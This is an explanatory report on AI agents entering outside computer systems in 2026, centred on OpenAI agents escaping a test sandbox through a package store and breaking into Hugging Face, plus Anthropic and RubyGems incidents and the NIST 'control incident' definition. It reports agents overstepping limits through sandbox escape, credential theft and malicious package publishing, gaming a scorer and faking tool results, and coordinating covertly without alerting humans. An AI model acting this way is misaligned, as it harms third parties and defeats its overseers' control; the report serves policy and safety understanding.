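# National security implications of AI systems gaining unintended access to external computer systems

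## How AI agents came to enter other organisations' systems in 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to take a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. In 2026, agents being tested or trained at several large AI developers used such tools to enter other organisations' computer systems, including company databases and government websites. Their operators had not told them to do this, and the systems' owners had not given them permission. In the best documented case, agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, spent a weekend in July inside the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

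An intrusion of this kind looks much like a deliberate attack to its victim. Hugging Face went to the police before anyone knew whose agents had broken in. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and wrote that the episode would then be an international crisis. Governments now have to decide how seriously to take an intrusion that uses the methods of a hostile intelligence service but may have no hostile person behind it.

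### Basic terms

Developers train and test agents in test environments, or sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that carry out the actions a model attempts and restrict what those actions can affect outside. An agent that gets past these restrictions still faces the internet's ordinary defences. In the Hugging Face case, agents got through those defences with methods that human intruders have long used. One is the zero-day, a software flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker knows about it, so no fix is ready. Another is the stolen credential, which is a password, key or token (a string of characters that one program presents to another to prove its rights). People sometimes leave credentials in public files by mistake, and anyone who finds one can log in as its owner. Once inside one machine, an intruder searches it for more credentials and uses them to reach the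 next, which security staff call lateral movement. The intruder usually also tries to widen its rights, up to "root" or administrator control, which allows almost any action on the machine.

Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. This text is the main evidence for why an agent acted as it did. When investigators write that an agent "believed" or "wanted" something, they mean that its chain of thought contained words to that effect.

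### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task names a target program and a flaw in it. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters called the "flag". Under the instructions, agents had to use only the named flaw, and any other route would count as failure.

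OpenAI wanted to measure the upper limit of its models' ability to attack, which it could not do if they refused. It therefore ran the tests without the classifiers, or filters, that block dangerous security work in its public products. Its first public account, OpenAI (2026), describes the models as having "reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can buy. The other was an internal research model of similar size, which OpenAI trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents and never meant to release. The internal model did most of the damage. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 95 per cent of the participating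 agents ran on the internal model.

Unsolvable tasks contributed to the problem, along with reduced refusals. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs may be impossible to exploit through the named flaw. OpenAI's *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of August 2026 states that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another. Agents trained to keep going and given a very large amount of computing time tended to look for another way to score when a task had no solution.

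#### From the test environment to the internet

The test environment had no direct internet connection, but OpenAI ran JFrog's Artifactory, a software package store, on its own machines so that agents could install what they needed. Artifactory could fetch packages from outside, and the agents got out through it.

The trouble started on May 12, when an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory, a package store, asking whether any other agent had a file it lacked. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. By May 26 agents were making Artifactory send internet requests on their behalf, and on June 26 they gained administrator control of it. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.

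Heavy agent traffic then brought Artifactory down on July 4. OpenAI's security team found the administrator-level break-in, blocked the flaw behind it and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Security tests resumed on July 7. The people in charge of the repair did not realise that agents had been communicating with one another, although a different OpenAI team had seen both the board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The record supports this conclusion, since the July intrusion repeated on a larger scale what OpenAI staff had already observed.

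Shortly after midnight UTC on July 8, agents were on the internet again through a separate zero-day in the rebuilt Artifactory. Late that evening, one agent, stuck on an impossible task, started a new message board by writing its messages in folder names. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

#### Why Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts a large share of the material that AI researchers publish, and the agents inferred that it might hold datasets or solutions for their test. OpenAI's statement of July 21 described an attempt to steal test answers, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were largely looking for information about the test's automated scorer, which they hoped to fool. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task, so most of them did not need an answer key. They had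 also read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag.

In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest hour, roughly 60 per cent were motivated mainly by the scorer, and 30 per cent were after solutions or the records of other agents' attempts. These figures are uncertain because an AI system classified the agents and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, but the chains of thought they quote are consistent with the figures. The effort was also unnecessary, because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check and an agent could have earned full marks by submitting the flag it already had.

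#### What the agents did there

On July 9, agents took over a test application that a customer of the cloud computing company Modal was running on Modal's machines. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, told Reuters that the customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026). The application gave the agents a more convenient base than Artifactory. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed file uploads, and posted them to the board.

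Early on July 11, an agent uploaded a specially built dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return some of its confidential data, including credentials for the production systems. That afternoon, agents ran their first commands on one of the company's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from a single process to administrator-level control across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed as one.

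By July 13 the agents had run code on 41 of the servers that process datasets and had root control of at least one production machine. They had copied four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's databases, cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network. They also read private datasets, most of them related to the security tests, and several times put private material on public pages. They posted one archive encrypted and split into five parts. In another case, an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied a few rows of a different private dataset into a public one.

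The agents made changes as well as reading data. They created new workloads with extensive rights inside connected clusters, joined the outside machine at Modal to Hugging Face's private network, and edited a private code repository, where they proposed a change under a bland and misleading description. That change never reached the company's working software. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. According to the company's later timeline, quoted by Schneier, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets apparently linked to the tests and some operational records of search queries. The harm to users was therefore small, although the agents' credentials would have allowed them to do a good deal more.

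#### How many agents took part

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round of tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Some coordinated the rest, assigning tasks and ordering them to hold or proceed. These totals come from Wijk and colleagues, who estimate that their records cover just over 90 per cent of the board's activity. Hugging Face could see only its own side and counted actions rather than agents. The daily figures in its technical timeline add up to 17,613 actions, according to Philipp Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

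At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large part of the swarm stopped running, including all eleven agents that the investigators' analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. The remaining agents copied the private source code about a day later.

Other details remain unsettled.

- Hugging Face's timeline begins at 02:28 UTC on July 9 because it includes preparations elsewhere. OpenAI dates the internet access to July 8 and the compromise of Hugging Face itself to July 11–13.
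- For the first root-level command on an outside sandbox, Dubach relays a time of 04:01 on July 9 from Hugging Face. OpenAI's first confirmed root access at the Modal customer's application came at 11:34.
- OpenAI counts 14 working user credentials found on July 10, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two.

The order of events is the same in every account.

#### Detection and disclosure

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in, through a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort security signals from background noise. The company shut the agents out on July 13. Its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial AI models, but those models' safety filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The team turned instead to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident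 disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and said that the company did not know which model was behind the attack and had informed law enforcement.

The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this exchange under July 16; OpenAI's technical report gives July 17.) On July 19, agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems set off an alert at the company. They gained administrator control of a cluster that day. The files that OpenAI staff preserved included Hugging Face credentials. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them on July 20, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two while responding to the breach, and the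 companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event.

OpenAI announced its role on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A week later, the company added that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. The full technical report and the independent investigation both came out on August 26.

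OpenAI states in that report that the monitoring it has since installed, which scans agents' chains of thought for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be right, but OpenAI improved the monitor with the July events in view, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch future incidents. OpenAI also reports from preliminary experiments that the software and standing instructions of its public coding product can reduce agents' tendency to attack systems outside their task to under one per cent of its former rate. This is somewhat reassuring about the products customers use, but less so about the research models inside developers, which often run without those protections.

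### Breakouts and misconfigured tests

OpenAI's agents had to get past a barrier to reach Hugging Face. In other cases, agents faced little or no barrier because whoever set up the test had left it connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed cases of the second kind on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations going back to April. During these breaches, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed intrusions during evaluations. Some of the year's incidents involved Irregular, a company that tests models' security skills for developers, so the operator at fault may not be the firm that built the model. Dubach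 notes that OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion as separate from incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models.

The two kinds of failure need different remedies. When a test is wrongly connected to outside systems, an agent can attack a stranger's machine simply by following its instructions for attacking a dummy target, and a correct network setting would have prevented this. In a breakout, the agent gets through a restriction that its operator did put in place, so more careful configuration alone will not be enough.

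Some episodes fall between the two. In May, OpenAI gave certain training runs limited internet access through a monitored gateway. Agents in those runs found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them to create a repository and set up a relay for further web traffic. OpenAI had allowed the internet access but not this use of it. The company has found no evidence linking this activity to the July intrusion, although that intrusion, about six weeks later, had the same target and used the same sort of exposed credential.

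### The dispute over the word "rogue"

Press reports soon described the models as having gone rogue. Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed that account to OpenAI, although she quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as referring only to a "significant security incident". Bubna of Modal also used the word, referring to "the rogue agent".

Alan Woodward, a computer security specialist at the University of Surrey, is among those who reject the label and think the agents pursued an assigned goal too far. Much of the early evidence supports this view. OpenAI called its models "hyperfocused" on the test. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped to write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously while it mapped out what it could do. Clement Delangue, the chief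 executive of Hugging Face, also saw no malicious intent, but he was speaking of OpenAI as a company, not its agents.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, calls the event a loss of control. The independent investigation, published a month after the first reports, considerably supports this description. Agents often acknowledged in their chains of thought that Hugging Face was outside the task, but very few held back for that reason. One wrote that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway. A scan of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

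The investigators also found behaviour that is hard to explain as over-literal pursuit of the assigned goal. Agents gave up their own chance of a good score to run risky experiments to help other agents. One agreed, under pressure from its peers, to end its run early with plenty of computing budget left so that they could learn how the scorer worked. Each agent had been assigned to solve its own task alone, but by the weekend of the attack many were working for what they called the "collective", which no person had told them to do.

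None of this amounts to hostility towards people. Agents faked tool results in at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, but they did so to deceive the automated scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive humans. In one exchange, an agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person into granting access), even though the agents were working from a hijacked machine. However, there was so much text that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read most of it, and they say they cannot rule out that it misled them.

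Woodward and Hobbhahn are partly answering different questions, one about what the agents were trying to do and the other about whether anyone was in charge of them. "Rogue" is a poor description of the agents' aims because it suggests they had a settled purpose of their own, whereas the records show a test-taking goal that spread and changed as agents influenced one another. Hobbhahn has the stronger case on whether anyone was in charge. OpenAI's agents were on the internet without permission from July 8, and the company did not begin to stop them until July 19. OpenAI's later summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), concedes that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed" and calls the episode a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, used the same phrase and added that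 it might be the last one.

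## What counts as unintended access

Unintended access occurs when an AI agent enters a computer system that its operator did not direct it to enter and that the system's owner did not permit it to enter. The operator is whoever is running the agent at the time, which may be the developer, a testing firm or a customer. This term is more exact than "rogue", which is too loose for deciding who has to act after an intrusion. Both conditions have to hold, so a break-in at a bank does not count if a criminal told the agent to do it. Nor does it count when an agent opens a public web page that nobody mentioned to it, because the site's owner has no reason to object.

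The definition requires entry but not harm. A failed attempt falls outside it, while an agent that enters a private system, finds nothing of interest and leaves has still gained unintended access.

### Control incidents and near-misses

The closest official equivalent is the "SI control incident", a term from a list of ten voluntary practices that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued jointly on October 16, 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* defines it as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator imposed to define the task or to keep people in charge of it.

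"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US executive branch's new name for AI. On September 29, President Trump ordered federal agencies to use it in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order, reprinted in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the term the same scope as "artificial intelligence" in existing federal law. An agent in an "SI control incident" therefore need not be superhuman at anything, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a theoretical machine that surpasses people in every intellectual domain, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains. The scope may change, because the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. Older documents keep the old name, so a single project can carry both. For example,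 Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented NIST's early thinking on incident management at a NIST workshop in May, in *AI Incident Management*, and NIST announced the workshop's findings in a November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

A control incident can happen entirely inside the operator's own network. The actions of OpenAI's agents would already have met the definition in late May, when they began to reach the internet through the company's package store, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The definition also covers implicit limits, so it can apply even if the operator never wrote down that its agents should stay off other people's servers. The agencies do not say how serious an action must be to count as "significant", and they leave a common severity scale to future work.

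A "near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. The first note an agent left for others in that store would probably qualify, because it did not break through any barrier but gave the agents a way to communicate.

A failed intrusion can count as an actual incident rather than a near-miss, because the agencies' definition measures whether the developer's limits on its agents failed. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a crude, unsuccessful attempt on June 17 to hack a US Department of Education website. The researchers, who work with Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, think the agents were OpenAI's and were only looking up school statistics. If so, the agents had already gone beyond their task when they tried the attack, and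 OpenAI's limits had failed, even though luck or good defenses protected the department.

#### What "uninstructed" excludes

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. In a footnote, the agencies exclude prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the agent follows it as an instruction. A backdoored model is one that somebody has secretly altered to behave in a way its operator does not expect. The agencies regard the agent's actions in both cases as instructed, because a person wanted the agent to take them.

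In Banerjee's hypothetical example of a backdoor, engineers at banks, defence contractors and government agencies adopt a compromised coding agent. The agent writes slightly more security flaws into their software than usual, and Chinese intelligence agencies use the flaws to get in. The agent is working as its saboteur intended, so the urgent task is to find the saboteur and the altered model. After a control incident, the operator instead has to work out why its own training, instructions or test set-up led to behaviour that nobody asked for. Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, puts the question as "whether the agent itself departed from its mandate".

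### Source and target

US law already defines a cybersecurity incident, in 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(2), as an event that, without legal authority, endangers or is about to endanger the secrecy, accuracy or accessibility of information or of the systems that hold it. The definition also covers violations, or imminent threats of violation, of law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. The agencies distinguish a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, from a control incident, in which an AI system is the source.

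The same event can be a control incident for the AI's developer and a cybersecurity incident for the organization whose systems the AI accesses, as when OpenAI's agents took over servers at Hugging Face.

Some control incidents involve no intrusion. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to Philadelphia police on July 18, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga. The agencies list unauthorised communication with outside parties as a possible control incident, along with unauthorised payments and the manipulation of physical machinery.

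Most cybersecurity incidents are not caused by a misbehaving AI system, even when the attackers use AI. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) cites an August warning from the NSA and other agencies that attackers were probing Siemens industrial controllers with AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers chose the target, and the scripts worked as the attackers intended.

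The statute's clause on acceptable use policies makes the boundary less clear than "source" and "target" suggest. Transluce found that agents sometimes broke the explicit usage policies of US government websites while collecting public data. Under a literal reading of the clause, this could be a cybersecurity incident even though no secrets were at risk, but "acceptable use policies" may refer only to an organisation's rules for its own staff and account holders. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that OpenAI maintains none of its agents' contacts with US government sites amounted to a breach. A breach usually means that someone accessed data or systems without authorisation, which is narrower than the statute's "incident".

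### Direction and permission

Whether access was unintended depends on whether the AI system's operator directed it and whether the external system's owner permitted it. An operator directs access when its instructions single out a system, by name or by description. A general research task does not direct access to any particular system, because it leaves the agent to decide where to look. An owner permits access by agreeing to it or by opening the system to the public, and the permission covers only what the owner's terms allow. These are everyday meanings, not definitions of "authorisation" under computer crime law.

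| | Owner permitted the access | Owner did not permit the access |
|---|---|---|
| Operator directed the access | Authorised security test, such as CISA's tests of two infrastructure organisations | Deliberate misuse, such as the probing of Siemens controllers |
| Operator did not direct the access | Ordinary browsing, such as agents reading public pages of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Unintended access, such as the Hugging Face intrusion |

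CISA's tests are the human equivalent of an authorised attack by an AI agent. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency's red team, whose members play the part of attackers, broke into several workstations at one organisation and spread through its network without setting off an alarm. Both organisations that CISA tested had requested the tests, so even a very thorough intrusion was legitimate, though the same methods would have been a crime without the request. The Siemens attackers used AI-written scripts rather than an agent, but they misused AI deliberately, as would a person who used an agent to attack the same controllers.

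An AI agent can exceed its operator's limits without gaining unintended access. Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read public information on two websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that the company found no use of SEC credentials and no access to accounts. The agents also shared SEC data on another website, according to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, and OpenAI judged parts of their behaviour inappropriate.

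Hugging Face is the clearest case of access that neither side wanted. Another case involves the Australian government's portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said one of OpenAI's agents entered the portal in June without permission and bypassed its access restrictions. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent opened patient records. Whether it did affects how serious the intrusion was, but not whether the access was unintended.

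### Hard cases

#### A live network described as a simulation

In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, the models were instructed to find a route to a hidden flag, as in a standard hacking exercise, and told that there was no internet access. But the test machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. Claude treated the real systems it encountered as part of the exercise, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

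The companies whose systems the model accessed had not agreed to an attack, and the operator had meant the model to attack a practice target instead. The access was therefore unintended, no matter how faithfully the model followed its instructions.

It is less clear that every such case is a control incident, because an agent that attacks what it was told to attack has hardly acted without instruction. However, the agencies include the exploitation of "a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", so an operator's mistake does not rule out a control incident. The best evidence is probably what the agent had noticed. If nothing suggested that the network was live, the fault lay in the set-up. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that Claude carried on after its reasoning showed that it had noticed a problem, when an implicit limit against attacking third parties should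 have applied.

#### Guessed addresses on a public website

An agent looking for a file may try likely addresses until the website returns something. The owner of a public site invites strangers to request pages, and that invitation usually covers guessing the address of a published document. It does not cover guessing if the site's terms forbid automated guessing, or if the agent has to defeat a login or a filter. A confidential file that the owner left unprotected by mistake is harder to classify, because the agent may have been unable to distinguish it from the public files around it. It seems reasonable to class this as unintended access only if there was some sign, such as a notice or a marking, that the file was private.

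Agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's site in one day, apparently to answer a benchmark question about school counsellors and harassment. Many of these requests were ordinary queries of public data, though excessive in number, and only the attempt to get past the site's filters was an attack. At Library and Archives Canada, where Cable and colleagues are not confident that the agents were OpenAI's, 13 of 899 requests carried attack content. Permission therefore has to be judged request by request, since a single session can contain both ordinary queries and attacks.

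An AI agent found US Census Bureau login credentials that someone had exposed online and used them to retrieve census data. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* notes that the data was public and only the way the agent got it was irregular. OpenAI acknowledged that the agent should not have used the credentials, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites*. The bureau had issued them to somebody else, so this was unintended access, although it did almost no harm.

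#### An instruction to succeed "by any means"

Suppose an operator tells an agent to get an answer by any means, and the agent breaks into a university's database to find it. This is unintended access because the operator did not direct the agent to break into that database and the university did not permit it. But the operator is much more to blame than one that set clear limits, as OpenAI did when it instructed agents in ExploitGym to use only the named flaw.

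An operator could also abuse such vagueness by giving an open-ended order and hoping the agent breaks into a useful system. That would be deliberate misuse, and the operator's messages and response to earlier intrusions would be better evidence of intent than the wording of the order. Whether the event also counts as a control incident depends on how far "implicit" limits reach, but it would be hard to argue that the agent ignored a restriction if the operator had waived them all in writing.

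#### An agent hijacked by a web page

If an agent follows instructions hidden in a malicious page and enters a company's network, the intrusion belongs with deliberate attacks, because whoever wrote the page intended it. Both conditions for unintended access hold on a literal reading, since the agent's operator did not direct the intrusion and the company did not permit it. The operator is also a victim, though perhaps a careless one.

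In their exclusion, the agencies say that an action resulting from an injection is not the "primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves room for mixed cases. For example, if the page told the agent only to copy a document, and the agent decided by itself to break into a second company to get it, the second break-in would be uninstructed.

Instructions from other agents are harder to classify. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were following orders from coordinators on the message board. If a coordinating agent counted as an "adversarial source", most of the attack would count as "instructed", and the definition would exclude most of the best-known control incident of the year. The agencies cannot have meant this, since they advise operators to restrict communication between agents to prevent unauthorised coordination. The sensible reading is that an adversarial source must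 trace back to a person or organisation outside the operator's control.

#### A state's agent that strays from its target

If an intelligence service sends an AI agent into a foreign ministry's network and the agent then enters a hospital's network that nobody assigned to it, the attack on the ministry is deliberate, but the entry into the hospital is unintended access. The entry is also a control incident within the intelligence service, because the agencies' definition covers agents in use as well as those in testing. The state's position is still quite different from that of a developer whose test went wrong, because the state chose to launch a hostile operation with a tool that might stray. Whether the state is responsible for the hospital intrusion under international law is a question of attribution, which classifying the access as unintended does not settle.

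### Does the definition serve only developers?

The TechRadar article objects that the agencies wrote for the companies whose agents cause the trouble. According to the article, four developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent behaviour between July and October, and about half reached an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The author's own tally is over 80 cases, but the article does not list them. The article also objects that excluding prompt injection leaves out companies whose purchased agents are hijacked.

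This criticism is fairly weak given the document's stated purpose. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and added that the practices may also apply to those that deploy them. CISA referred more specifically to "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. These organisations need a definition that starts from the agent because they are the ones who can stop it and find out why it acted. A victim can still treat the event as a cybersecurity incident under existing rules, and the practices include notifying third parties.

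Hijacked agents fall under a different part of NIST's work. In their May slides, Raunak and Cihon separated attacks on AI systems, including prompt injection, from harm that AI systems cause through misuse or malfunction. Control incidents are only part of the malfunction category. NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incident response, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. The plan has no deadlines, so a company that buys an agent today has little official guidance on what to do if someone hijacks it.

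The objection becomes stronger if people use the definition outside its intended setting. Green expects the definition to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and evidence requests in lawsuits. A supplier could then cite the footnote to deny that a control incident took place, although the customer's losses would be the same whether the agent had strayed or an attacker had hijacked it. The victim would struggle to dispute this, because the operator usually holds the instructions and chains of thought that show whether an action was "uninstructed". Hugging Face's logs recorded what the agents did on its servers, but not what OpenAI had told them to do.

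## The kinds of cyber threat involved

Security agencies usually sort cyber threats by which of three properties of a computer system they harm. Confidentiality means only people with permission can read the system's data. Integrity means nobody has altered its data or software without permission. Availability means the system works when its users need it. A single intrusion often harms more than one of these. US law uses the same three properties to define a cybersecurity incident. Some things AI agents did in 2026, such as leaving messages for one another on other people's websites, do little direct harm but make other threats worse.

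The table gives the position in early December 2026. It covers what agents did without instruction and leaves out attacks that people directed.

| Threat | What it harms | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and reuse of credentials | Confidentiality, and often the other two | Has happened |
| Tampering with shared software | Integrity | Has happened, on a small scale |
| Overload of a service by mass requests | Availability | Has happened, with limited disruption |
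| Hidden communication among agents | Nothing directly, but it helps other attacks | Has happened |
| Access left behind after an intrusion | All three | Has happened, until the victims removed it |
| A model copying itself to outside machines | All three | Hypothetical |
| False information sent to people | Integrity | Has happened |
| Reasoning that misleads an automated monitor | Nothing directly, but it delays detection | Seen only in tests |
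| Physical damage to power, water or hospitals | Public safety | Hypothetical |

### Theft and reuse of credentials

An intruder with a stolen password or key doesn't need to exploit a software flaw, looks like a legitimate user, and keeps access until someone revokes the credential.

One of Anthropic's misconfigured tests shows how an agent can steal credentials from a company that has nothing to do with its task. Anthropic's testing partner had invented a target company whose name matched the web address of a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one online and attacked it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model took credentials for the company's applications and servers and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In a longer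 assessment in September, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the intrusion went beyond a breach of confidentiality. By its July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three victims across the three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

Intelligence services value stolen credentials because they give lasting access that is hard to detect. If an AI agent accidentally steals credentials during a test, whatever it reads may also end up in the test records. If the victim were a defence contractor, the logs of the private company running the test could then contain secret material, which that company's staff or a later intruder might read.

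### Tampering with shared software

Programmers build most software partly from ready-made packages, which their tools download from public registries. A package runs with whatever rights the installing machine gives it, and a malicious one can reach many organisations at once. Malicious packages are the most common form of supply-chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with something that many systems rely on.

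#### The PyPI package

In another of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a flag. In a document for the company's new programmers, it found instructions to install a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python packages, but no package by that name existed. The model reasoned that if it published a malicious package under that name, the company's machines would install it.

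To publish on the real PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It tried credentials for online payment processors and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a number. When this failed, it found a free email service, registered and published three versions of the package. US Rep. Casar's office later complained that Anthropic had not fully explained how the model tried to obtain funds or how close it came to succeeding.

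The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it, and 15 systems ran it in that time. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point that Mythos 5 had set up. The model had no prior information about the company, but it used the credentials to enter one of the company's databases.

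Early in the run, the model wrote in its chain of thought that publishing such a package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it was using was a simulation, partly because the year shown on the machines was 2026.

Government departments, their contractors and power companies install software packages from the same registries as everyone else. Whoever publishes a bad package has little control over who installs it, so an AI agent that publishes one to attack a harmless practice target can end up inside a sensitive network.

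#### RubyGems

In May, OpenAI's agents used RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language, to collect documents from UK council websites. A related service, RubyDoc.info, automatically builds documentation for RubyGems packages. The agents published packages that made RubyDoc's servers run their code and fetch the documents. They then put the results into new packages on RubyGems, where they could retrieve them. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) quotes the security firm Socket as saying that the packages "do not appear designed for mass developer compromise".

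The documents were already public, which puzzled researchers at the time. OpenAI later explained that its agents had used the platform "to access the internet to carry out benign tasks", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*. The agents most likely had no adequate connection of their own and used RubyDoc's.

The agents also tried to steal other users' API keys, the credentials programmers use to publish their packages. They tried to exploit a flaw that RubyGems' maintainers did not find until July. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) explains that the flaw could expose one account's key to another person for up to an hour. The maintainers found no sign that anyone had misused a key, but their logs cover only a recent period. This was the most dangerous part of the episode because an agent with a stolen key could have published altered versions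 of software that programmers already trusted, whereas few people had any reason to install the packages full of council documents.

A September report by the Nightingale Collective, a non-profit, attributed the attack to OpenAI. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names or author fields, and the agents had fetched 49 of the same files as agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) found the similar choice of files and methods the most convincing evidence. RubyGems says it cannot establish the attribution from its own records, according to Gridinsoft's *RubyGems May Attack*. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were on RubyGems, but the statement quoted by Infosecurity Magazine does not mention the attempted theft of keys.

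### Overload of a service

Every request to a service uses some computing time, and suspicious requests also take up staff time. Enough requests can shut out ordinary users even if each one is harmless.

The flood of packages overloaded the RubyGems security team, which spent hours dealing with it and closed the registry to new accounts for four days, until May 16. Existing users could still upload and download packages, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *OpenAI ajanları sınırı aştı 500’den fazla zararlı paket kaldırıldı*. The loss of availability was therefore modest, and it came from the team's precautions rather than a server failure.

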